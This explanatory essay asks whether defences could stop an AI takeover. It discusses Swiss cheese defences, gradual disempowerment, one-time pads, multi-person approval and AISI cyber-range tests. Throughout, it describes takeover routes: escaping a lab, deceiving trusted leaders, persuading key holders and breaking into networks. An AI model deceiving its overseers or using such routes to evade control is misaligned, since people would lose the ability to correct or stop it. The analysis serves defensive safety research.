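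| Chance of success at each point (p) | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | One attack gets past three barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 94.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 0.01% |

These figures are illustrative, but the middle column shows why modest hardening can look pointless. Halving the AI's chance of success on every route, from 50% to 25%, still leaves the overall risk above 94%. Cutting each chance to 5% lowers the overall risk to about 40%. Real attempts also wouldn't be independent, since one failure might alert people to the others.

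The right-hand column describes the idea behind what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes but other layers can stop what gets through. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends this approach but also states its limit in a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover. Its example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once and threatens to fire again. Defenders would have to interrupt that sequence at some step, and better hospital backups would not interrupt it.

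Even this attack has several steps, though, and other attacks would share some of them. If an AI has to escape a laboratory's computers before it can make a virus, hack a power grid or bribe an official, securing those computers better makes all three attacks harder. The weakest-point premise is therefore less convincing when an AI's routes to power share a step than when it has many separate routes.

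Timing may matter as much as the number of gaps. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period in which AI can attack them before that work is finished. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky notes that some people have developed psychosis through talking to chatbots, and asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. His example shows that defences can arrive late even when the danger comes from a commercial product, but a late defence could still shorten the dangerous period.

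Demski adds premise 3, which is that if the best AIs are working together towards a takeover, they could produce poor defences against it, or none. How much this matters depends on whether defenders have any AI they can trust.

### Takeover without an attack

In *AI 2027*, for example, the government itself lets Agent-5 in, so no firewall can keep it out. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing either why leaders would not trust the misaligned AIs, or how those AIs would fail to take over despite being trusted. He predicted that people would need AI tools to help them resist manipulation, but that nobody could build those tools until 2028, and by then the misaligned AI might already be undermining whoever was building them.

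Some employees in the scenario might become suspicious, but Kokotajlo doubts that this would be enough, because they could not tell an AI that is plotting against them from one that behaves reasonably but not quite as they would like, and those who concluded it was dangerous would not persuade enough of the others. This is a case of Carlsmith's undetectable strategy, since everyone can see what the AI is doing but they can't agree on what it means.

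An AI that depends on people's trust is also vulnerable while it earns that trust. The Spectator reports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it work at first, and remarks that this would be a weakness because people could still shut it down. MIRI expects the AI to use this period to make itself indispensable. So measures that let a hospital or power company run without its AI could matter, if people maintain them before they come to rely on the AI completely.

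Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AIs coordinating to seek power, so there may be no plot to uncover. They observe that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. They think we rarely notice how much this need for workers matters because we have never seen a society without it.

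In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of national income, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, most of this income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that lets AI make the decisions. According to Kulveit and colleagues, those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who don't.

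Governments could change in a similar way. They currently depend on citizens for taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments can take less notice of their people when this dependence weakens. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken that check and might stop protests before they started. People could not easily use one institution to rescue another, either. If voters asked the government to protect their jobs, companies that had grown rich from AI could spend part of their wealth persuading it not to.

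People might remain comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which living standards hold up while people lose their say, and a harsher one in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this kind of loss of control isn't caused by a single agent or defined by a single event. Defenders therefore have no intruder to keep out or outbreak to detect.

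It is debatable whether this gradual loss of influence counts as a takeover. AIs would end up with lasting control that people never wanted them to have, but this could happen without any AI seeking control or being a superintelligence. The distinction matters in practice because exposing Agent-5's deception might turn people against it, while a gradual loss of influence may involve no deception to expose.

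The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual story told by Kulveit and colleagues makes society too passive, because it describes only feedback that makes the problem worse and largely leaves out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently the Writers Guild of America went on strike over issues that included the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to adopt AI in different ways.

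These examples make a smooth, worldwide slide less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers no longer need workers. The dispute is therefore partly about timing, since resistance has a much better chance while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

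Premise 4 shows that a city could install excellent air filters and keep perfect backups and still lose control of its future. But hardening also includes the limits on automation and the human approval of major decisions that Bernardi and colleagues list, and these are directly relevant to the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Competition would make such rules hard to keep, especially for a country that adopted them alone.

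### From insufficient to useless

If the first two premises are right, and for any set of defences there is some strategy that would defeat it, then no set of defences can guarantee safety. But defences are useless only if the chance of takeover is the same with them as without them, which is a much stronger claim.

P(takeover | defences) = P(takeover | no defences)

If hardening lowered the chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 70%, it would be extremely valuable, though still badly insufficient. Hardening could help this much even if a winning strategy exists, because the AI also has to find the strategy, obtain what it needs and carry it out before anyone interferes. Similarly, probably every medieval castle could have fallen to some method of attack, but lords kept building them because a particular enemy might lack the method or run out of food first.

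Scher and colleagues argue against relying on defence in place of a halt. Their argument only requires that defence would probably fail, not that no defence matters. A reader could accept everything they say about resilience and still want better backups.

People who do hold the stronger claim can reasonably reply that better defences may barely change our chance of winning. A beginner who studies chess openings for a month becomes a better player, but their chance of beating Stockfish stays close to zero. If a superintelligence is that far ahead of us, an insufficient defence is little better in practice than a useless one.

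The Intrinsic Perspective objected that a brilliant player can still lose from a bad enough position. Kokotajlo answers that if the first superintelligence is misaligned, then once the company that built it and the US government both trust it, it is the superior player and also has "the better hand of cards". Kokotajlo suspects that real events would be messier than those in *AI 2027*, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, but still thinks the outlook would be grim.

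This reply depends on how large the AI's advantage has become, and we can't infer that from the existence of an unforeseen strategy. Carlsmith points out that even for a superintelligence, it can matter how its hacking or persuasion compares with the efforts of weaker AIs defending people, and that restricting a dangerous AI's options "isn't all or nothing". An obstacle that doesn't stop the AI might still affect whether it tries to take over.

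Kokotajlo also concedes that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and deploy defences. Kokotajlo accepts, too, that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, if a rival company with a well-aligned superintelligence could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough, but expects power to be too concentrated by then for this to happen. This expectation is a reason to doubt defences that arrive after an AI has gained trust, factories and a long lead. It is not a reason to dismiss measures that could keep an AI from getting that far.

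## Whether any digital defence can hold against a far smarter attacker

Some digital defences should work like the rules of chess, because they rely on limits that bind any attacker, however clever. Stockfish beats every human at chess, but it still cannot move a rook diagonally. If these defences work the same way, an AI could know many strategies that people have never imagined and still be unable to break them.

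### Limits that bind any intelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that engineers may be able to build reliable safeguards on the limits of computation, information theory and physics, because a superintelligence would still have to work within them. They expect such safeguards to make the AI use more time, computing power or energy, and to raise the chance that somebody notices the attack, but they do not promise a perfect defence.

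One approach to this question uses the method of security engineering, which has four components. Primitives are basic building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, such as ciphers. Protocols define how the primitives work together, and practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable. A threat model describes precisely what the attacker can do. The threat model matters most here because it replaces "safe against a superintelligence", which no engineer can check, with a claim that an engineer can check, such as "safe against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and sees every message but not the key".

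The firmest of these limits comes from information theory, since no amount of thought can extract information that a message does not contain. Physics also limits what anyone can predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion. Removing them would take perfectly precise measurements, which quantum physics rules out, so some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence. An AI with a long and complicated plan would therefore have to watch events and adjust as it went, which gives defenders something to detect or cut off. This limit doesn't help against attacks that need no such prediction, such as stealing a password.

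Computational limits are the most disputed. Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest route through 500 towns. Most mathematicians believe that no fast method can find the shortest route for every possible set of towns, but the firm only needs a route through its own 500. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results of this kind concern fully general methods, and that a particular case may have some regularity a clever solver can exploit. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more broadly that such results are a poor reason to expect AI to be weak, because an AI can draw on extra resources and a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate gain.

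Both objections work well against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak in general, but RAND's hypothesis requires less than that. A defender only has to make the problem that guards the system hard for the AI, and can choose one with no known regularity to exploit. Cryptographers routinely choose such problems, but for almost every cipher in use, nobody has proved that no regularity exists.

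### A message that the AI cannot read

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their hypothesis with Alice, who wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan, which is trying to intercept it. They give AIvan increasing abilities, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add another layer of defence each time.

Alice starts with ordinary encryption, in which her computer scrambles the message using a secret key. If AIvan gets into the computer and finds the key, a strong cipher no longer protects the message. So Alice and Bob move their keys to a device that AIvan cannot reach through a network.

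Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, which may reveal what it is doing. The next layer is Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks those signals.

AIvan might then attack the mathematics behind the encryption. Most internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without having shared one before. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break its older forms, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

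AIvan might still know mathematics that no human knows, so Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, a string of random bits as long as the message. Each bit comes from something like a fair coin toss, and only Alice and Bob have copies of the pad. Alice flips each bit of her message where the pad has a 1 and leaves it unchanged where the pad has a 0. Bob uses his copy to reverse the changes, and then both destroy their copies.

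The simplest case is a message of one bit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. AIvan knows Alice well and is 80% sure that she will say yes. It intercepts the scrambled bit, which is 1. Either she said yes and the pad bit was 0, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or she said no and the pad bit was 1, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance that she said yes is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, so AIvan has learned nothing about her answer from the scrambled bit.

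The same holds for a message m of any length n. Whatever Alice wrote, each possible scrambled text c is equally likely:

P(c | m) = 1/2ⁿ for every m, so P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c) = P(m).

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949. It holds regardless of the attacker's intelligence or computing power. AIvan could try every possible pad, but it would get every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was real.

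Ordinary encryption is different because it protects long messages with a short key, often 256 bits. If AIvan tried every key on a long message, usually only one would give readable text, so the scrambled text contains enough information to recover the message. Security therefore depends on how long it takes to find the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. A general proof that such encryption is secure would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

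The pad's guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob have a new random bit for every bit they send, a trustworthy way to deliver the pads, and the discipline never to use one twice. The Soviet Union duplicated some of its pads during the Second World War, which let American codebreakers read parts of its secret traffic. The pad also hides only what a message says, so Alice and Bob need something else to detect tampering. These requirements are much easier to meet for a few vital links, such as one between a government and a missile base, than for a billion phones.

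Even a perfect one-time pad protects a message only in transit. A superintelligent attacker could wait until the recipient has decoded the message, then persuade him to read it aloud.

### When the mathematics turns out to be weaker than people thought

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. The companies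 named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the weaknesses are.

The announcement is relevant to AIvan's later rounds, in which the attacker learns mathematics that the defenders lack. Anthropic says that people usually trust a cipher after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. That record is good evidence that the cipher can resist attackers as able as those who have already tried, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a more capable one. In this case, models well short of superintelligence helped find weaknesses in cryptography that people were still relying on.

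However, the defenders found the weaknesses during deliberate testing, told the US government and had a replacement available. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They had previously expected the move to take several years. Even so, two of the best-equipped technology companies in the world need months to replace their encryption, and a misaligned superintelligence that found a similar weakness would be very unlikely to warn anyone before using it. New encryption also can't protect old encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

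Post-quantum cryptography, the replacement, also rests on unproved assumptions, though different ones. The main standards depend on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum method for solving some lattice problems, unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the method does not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised people to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography. The switch is worth making, but only the one-time pad has a proof of security that would hold against AIvan.

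### Air gaps and the people beside them

In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Barten objects that people have already defeated most of the safeguards RAND finds promising. An air gap separates a computer from all outside networks, but Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, crossed one and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Faraday cages and encryption fail if an AI can manipulate the people in charge of them. Limiting how much data can leave a system may not help if the AI needs to send only a little. Barten particularly disputes RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. If humans have beaten them, Barten sees no reason to expect them to hold against a superintelligence.

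Stuxnet shows that an air gap does not guarantee safety, but it does less to undermine RAND's more modest claim that safeguards can slow an attack, increase the resources it takes and make it easier to notice. Stuxnet's makers had to learn a lot about the plant's equipment beforehand, and a person or device had to carry the software across the gap. Once inside, the software could not easily receive new instructions, so its makers had to plan for what it would find. A superintelligence would plan much better than they did, but the limits on prediction would apply to it too. It also could not simply send a copy of itself, because an ordinary control computer is far too small to run today's strongest AIs, let alone a superintelligence.

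A hospital's offline backup also relies on an air gap, and staff cross it whenever they connect the disk to make a new copy. If malicious software is already on the hospital's computers, it could damage the backup then. Keeping several older copies that nobody reconnects makes it less likely that every copy is ruined, but this takes more disks, and restoring from an older copy loses the most recent records.

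People are the recurring weakness in Barten's list. Barten recalls Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, more than a decade old, in which Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Yudkowsky often succeeded with only human powers of persuasion. But the gatekeeper sometimes won, and a defence can make use of that.

### How many people an AI would have to persuade

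Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people a "side channel", meaning a way around a security protocol. They hypothesise that even a highly capable AI could not be sure of persuading people, and would risk detection if it relied on doing so. Their remedy is to require several people to act together, either to authorise an action or to reconstruct a secret key that has been split into pieces. For example, any three of five people could reconstruct the key, but two people together would learn nothing about it.

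The RAND report concludes that this can reduce AIvan's chance to something "vanishingly small". The reasoning is the same as for an attack that must get past several barriers. If ten people must approve an action and the AI has an independent 50% chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Barten would be excited if this were true but is not sure it is.

The doubtful word is "independently". Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has found a method that works on everyone, such as a forged order that all ten believe. Call that chance q, the chance of persuading one person by ordinary means p, and the number of people n. The AI's overall chance is then:

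q + (1 − q)pⁿ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.10.

| People who must agree | All decide independently | With a 10% chance of a method that works on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

Going from one approver to ten still cuts the risk by more than four-fifths. Adding ten more barely reduces it further, because the remaining risk comes from a weakness they all share. At that point it is better to make the approvers less alike. They could work for different organisations, use different sources of information and check the facts in person rather than on a screen. Even this might not stop an AI that threatened all of them at once.

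Requiring everyone's approval also makes legitimate action harder. If each of ten people is available 95% of the time, all ten are available only 60% of the time, which is too little for an emergency shutdown. Requiring any seven of the ten raises availability to 99.9%. But if the AI has a 50% chance of getting each approval, this change also raises its chance of getting enough of them from 0.1% to 17%. Long chains of approval are therefore better suited to actions that should almost never happen, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen from storage, than to actions that people may need within minutes.

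The calculation leaves out the risk of being reported, which favours the defenders. In the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky could keep talking after an argument failed. In a well-run facility, someone who refuses a strange request also reports it, and a single report could end the attempt. An AI with a 50% chance of persuading each person has only a one-in-eight chance of persuading all of the first three.

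Nobody knows what p and q would be for a superintelligence, but experiments give some idea of how persuasive AI already is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In text conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI also did better than laypeople and elite competitive debaters, and it was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

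*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. The experiment included 3,160 people who used a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

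That contrast is mildly encouraging for defenders. An AI that has to argue openly leaves a conversation that colleagues can read, and an organisation can forbid its key holders to discuss the keys with any AI. But persuading someone to change their mind about a policy is very different from persuading a key holder to break the rules, since the key holder may lose a job or go to prison. The experiments also measured average shifts, which cannot show whether one argument would work on every member of a group. They give some reason to worry about p but hardly any information about q.

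### From patches to proofs

Other attacks exploit faulty software, which people normally patch. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favour defenders strongly, contrary to the common view that real cybersecurity is a lost cause. He argues that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, it will find lots of bugs. But if equally good tools are openly available, developers can run them before releasing a program, leaving no bugs for the attacker to find.

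Buterin supports this with a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code, assuming the best security techniques are used. The figures come from a survey he had an AI research tool carry out, so they are fairly weak evidence. He also mentions progress in isolating programs from each other, which limits the damage a flaw in one can do.

Buterin's endgame requires the defenders to have an AI that is on their side and about as good at finding flaws as the attacker's. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developer's tools find 990 of them. An attacker with the same tools would find nothing new, but one with better tools might find five of the remaining ten, and one of those might be enough to break in. A superintelligence far ahead of every other AI would have the better tools.

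A released patch also does nothing until someone installs it. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, covers the computers that run industrial equipment such as pumps and turbines. It reports CISA's view that attack software built on AI agents changes the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. Many industrial systems can't install patches within three days, so the consultancy recommends that owners reduce the systems' exposure to the internet. Another advantage of this measure is that owners can disconnect a pump from the internet without knowing what is wrong with its software.

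Formal verification goes further than patching. A programmer writes an exact specification of what the program must do, then proves mathematically that it does so for every possible input, including any that a superintelligence might think of and a human tester would not. Testing cannot cover every input, because even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs.

*Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) builds on this by proposing that AI write programs together with proofs that the programs meet human requirements, and that hardware check each proof before running the code. Even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Finding a proof may take extraordinary skill, but a small, simple program can check it mechanically. In principle, people could therefore use code from an AI they did not trust, as long as they trusted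 the checker and the specification.

The specification is the harder of these to trust. Suppose someone proves that the software of a hospital's drug pump never gives more than the dose on its screen. The proof does not stop a nurse from entering the wrong dose, or an intruder from changing the prescription before the nurse reads it. A longer specification can cover each such case, but only if somebody thinks of it first. So although the proof removes the problem of unforeseen strategies from the code, the problem remains in the specification.

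A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. In 2018, researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through small differences in timing. A proof about a program's results would not normally have covered timing, so it could have been correct even while the processor leaked secrets. Buterin accepts that hardware standards must rise too, and suggests that manufacturers design their production lines for critical components around specific verification methods.

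Buterin expects some bugs to remain because human intentions are complicated and hard to describe, and others because companies will prefer writing more code to securing the code they have. He argues that neither reason applies to whether an attacker can gain full control of "the thing keeping us alive". The second is unlikely to apply, since people would have strong incentives to pay for security there. The first is harder to dismiss. "No outsider may control this power station" is a short sentence, but anyone writing a formal version has to define control, decide who counts as an outsider and cover every route by which one might influence the machines.

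Buterin also disputes the view that secure code is out of reach. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they cannot write code free of security flaws, he says, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a superintelligence could break any system but could not build a secure one. It shows that secure systems might be possible in that world, though people would still need to have them in place before the attack.

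### The Zero Energy tests

Current AI can already defeat a small, weakly defended company network in simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates such a company network. AISI describes the range as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

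AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest so far, a simulated company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to show whether a model could find a route through a network in which nobody had planted one. Security specialists helped build this range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

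The number of runs in the table is from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and the other figures are from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
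| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest of these runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

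Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched for attacks or responded to them. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users.

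AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could each improve the models' results.

The test had no defenders, which matters most for RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards to slow an attacker down so that people can notice and respond. In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra was active for 15 hours, perhaps long enough for a good security team to detect it and disconnect the research systems, but the test can't show whether a team would have done so. Hardening a network and leaving it unattended was not enough. The delay also shrank from 42.6 hours to 15.4 between two successive models. If that trend continues, people may soon have too little time to react without automated help.

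Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22% for the attacker. Even at that rate, most attacks on this network would succeed. But all twelve runs used the same network design with the same configuration mistake, so they can't show how many other networks would fall.

Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, at least double the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

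OpenAI has a threshold called Critical for models with especially dangerous cyber abilities. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

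These models are commercially available, and nobody thinks they are superintelligent. Their results make it hard to believe that today's ordinary safeguards would keep out something far more capable, which supports Barten's criticism. But Zero Energy relied mainly on conventional protections, so the results don't show whether stronger measures, such as a one-time pad or a verified program, would work in practice.

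### How many systems would have to hold

Barten's broadest objection is that people probably cannot add layers of human approval around everything an AI might misuse, such as weapons, water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars, many of which are connected to the internet. The RAND report says that security judgements need to be re-evaluated repeatedly and thoroughly, and Barten thinks this could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Cryptography also would not help against weapons based on new science.

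Barten still thinks hardening is worth attempting, partly because it would, if successful, work against any AI, whoever runs it. A company may align its own model, but someone with a copy of an open model can remove its good behaviour. A water plant that no AI can control is safe from both the company's model and the altered one. Barten would be noticeably less worried if governments reduced the number of people with access to weapons of mass destruction and vital infrastructure, increased the number of people an AI would have to convince to gain access, and tracked how dangerous AI's abilities were becoming.

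Reducing the number of dangerous controls may help more than strengthening each one. Suppose an AI needs only one successful break-in, and each system has an independent 99.9% chance of holding. The chance that all of them hold is 37% with 1,000 systems and 98% with 20. A city could therefore disconnect the equipment that doesn't need a network, then spend its money on proofs, guards and multiple approvals for the few systems that do.

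## Surviving an attack and keeping control

An AI might still reach a dangerous control even if a city leaves few of them connected, so it matters what people could save afterwards. An attack could cause human extinction, or kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors. People could also lose control of their future, with or without many deaths. A defence against one of these outcomes may be useless against another. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but people still decided what happened next. In the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might lose control while living comfortably.

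According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an argument that AI would cause human extinction has to explain both how a disaster begins and why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, because people live in many places and some could adapt even after severe disruption. Humanity could permanently lose control without all of these failing, since people could survive and still have no realistic way to regain their influence.

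*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Good backups make a hospital harder to incapacitate, but they don't give its patients more say in who governs them.

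| Measure | Extinction | Mass death | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote refuge with its own food | Might keep a few people alive | Saves almost nobody | No help unless the survivors can retake power |
| Clean air and respirators | Make it harder for a disease to reach everyone | Could save a great many lives | Help only if the AI needs a pandemic, or the threat of one |
| Limits on automation in government | Little direct help | Little direct help | Slow the handover of decisions |

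Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that if misaligned AIs took over, a large fraction of people would die but extinction would be unlikely. It describes the subject as very speculative and adds that whether one expects 25% or 90% of people to die should make little difference for most purposes. That advice is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to build a refuge, because a refuge matters only if hardly anyone else survives.

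### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published a RAND report on the first of these outcomes, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

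The RAND team first considered nuclear war. They think some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) lists three ways RAND's report considers for an AI to cause such a war: a government might put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people in that chain, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

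Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with almost 100% lethality, and an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to hunt them down. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but it could not rule it out.

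The third case was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

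In all three cases, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. So extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but not impossible.

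The last requirement is reassuring at present, because the data centres that AI runs on would soon lose power if most people died. It would be much less reassuring in the *AI 2027* scenario, where robots are plentiful well before the attack. The report also considers combined attacks. A pathogen could be less lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors gathered, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

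In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only these three methods. This is the problem of unforeseen strategies again. But the team's point about dispersal still partly holds, because even an unforeseen method of killing everyone would have to reach submarine crews and remote islands as well as cities.

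Vermeer rejects halting AI development as a precaution, because people greatly value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would lower the risk of extinction whether the attacker is an AI or a person.

### An eighteenfold reduction in disease

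In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates how much his proposed defences could slow the pandemic in *AI 2027*. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, and that quarantine could reduce it by another factor of 3 if people learned within hours that they were infected and isolated themselves. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs might add a factor of 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, and Buterin gives the combined effect as "perhaps 10-20x".

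He is reducing the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If it is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

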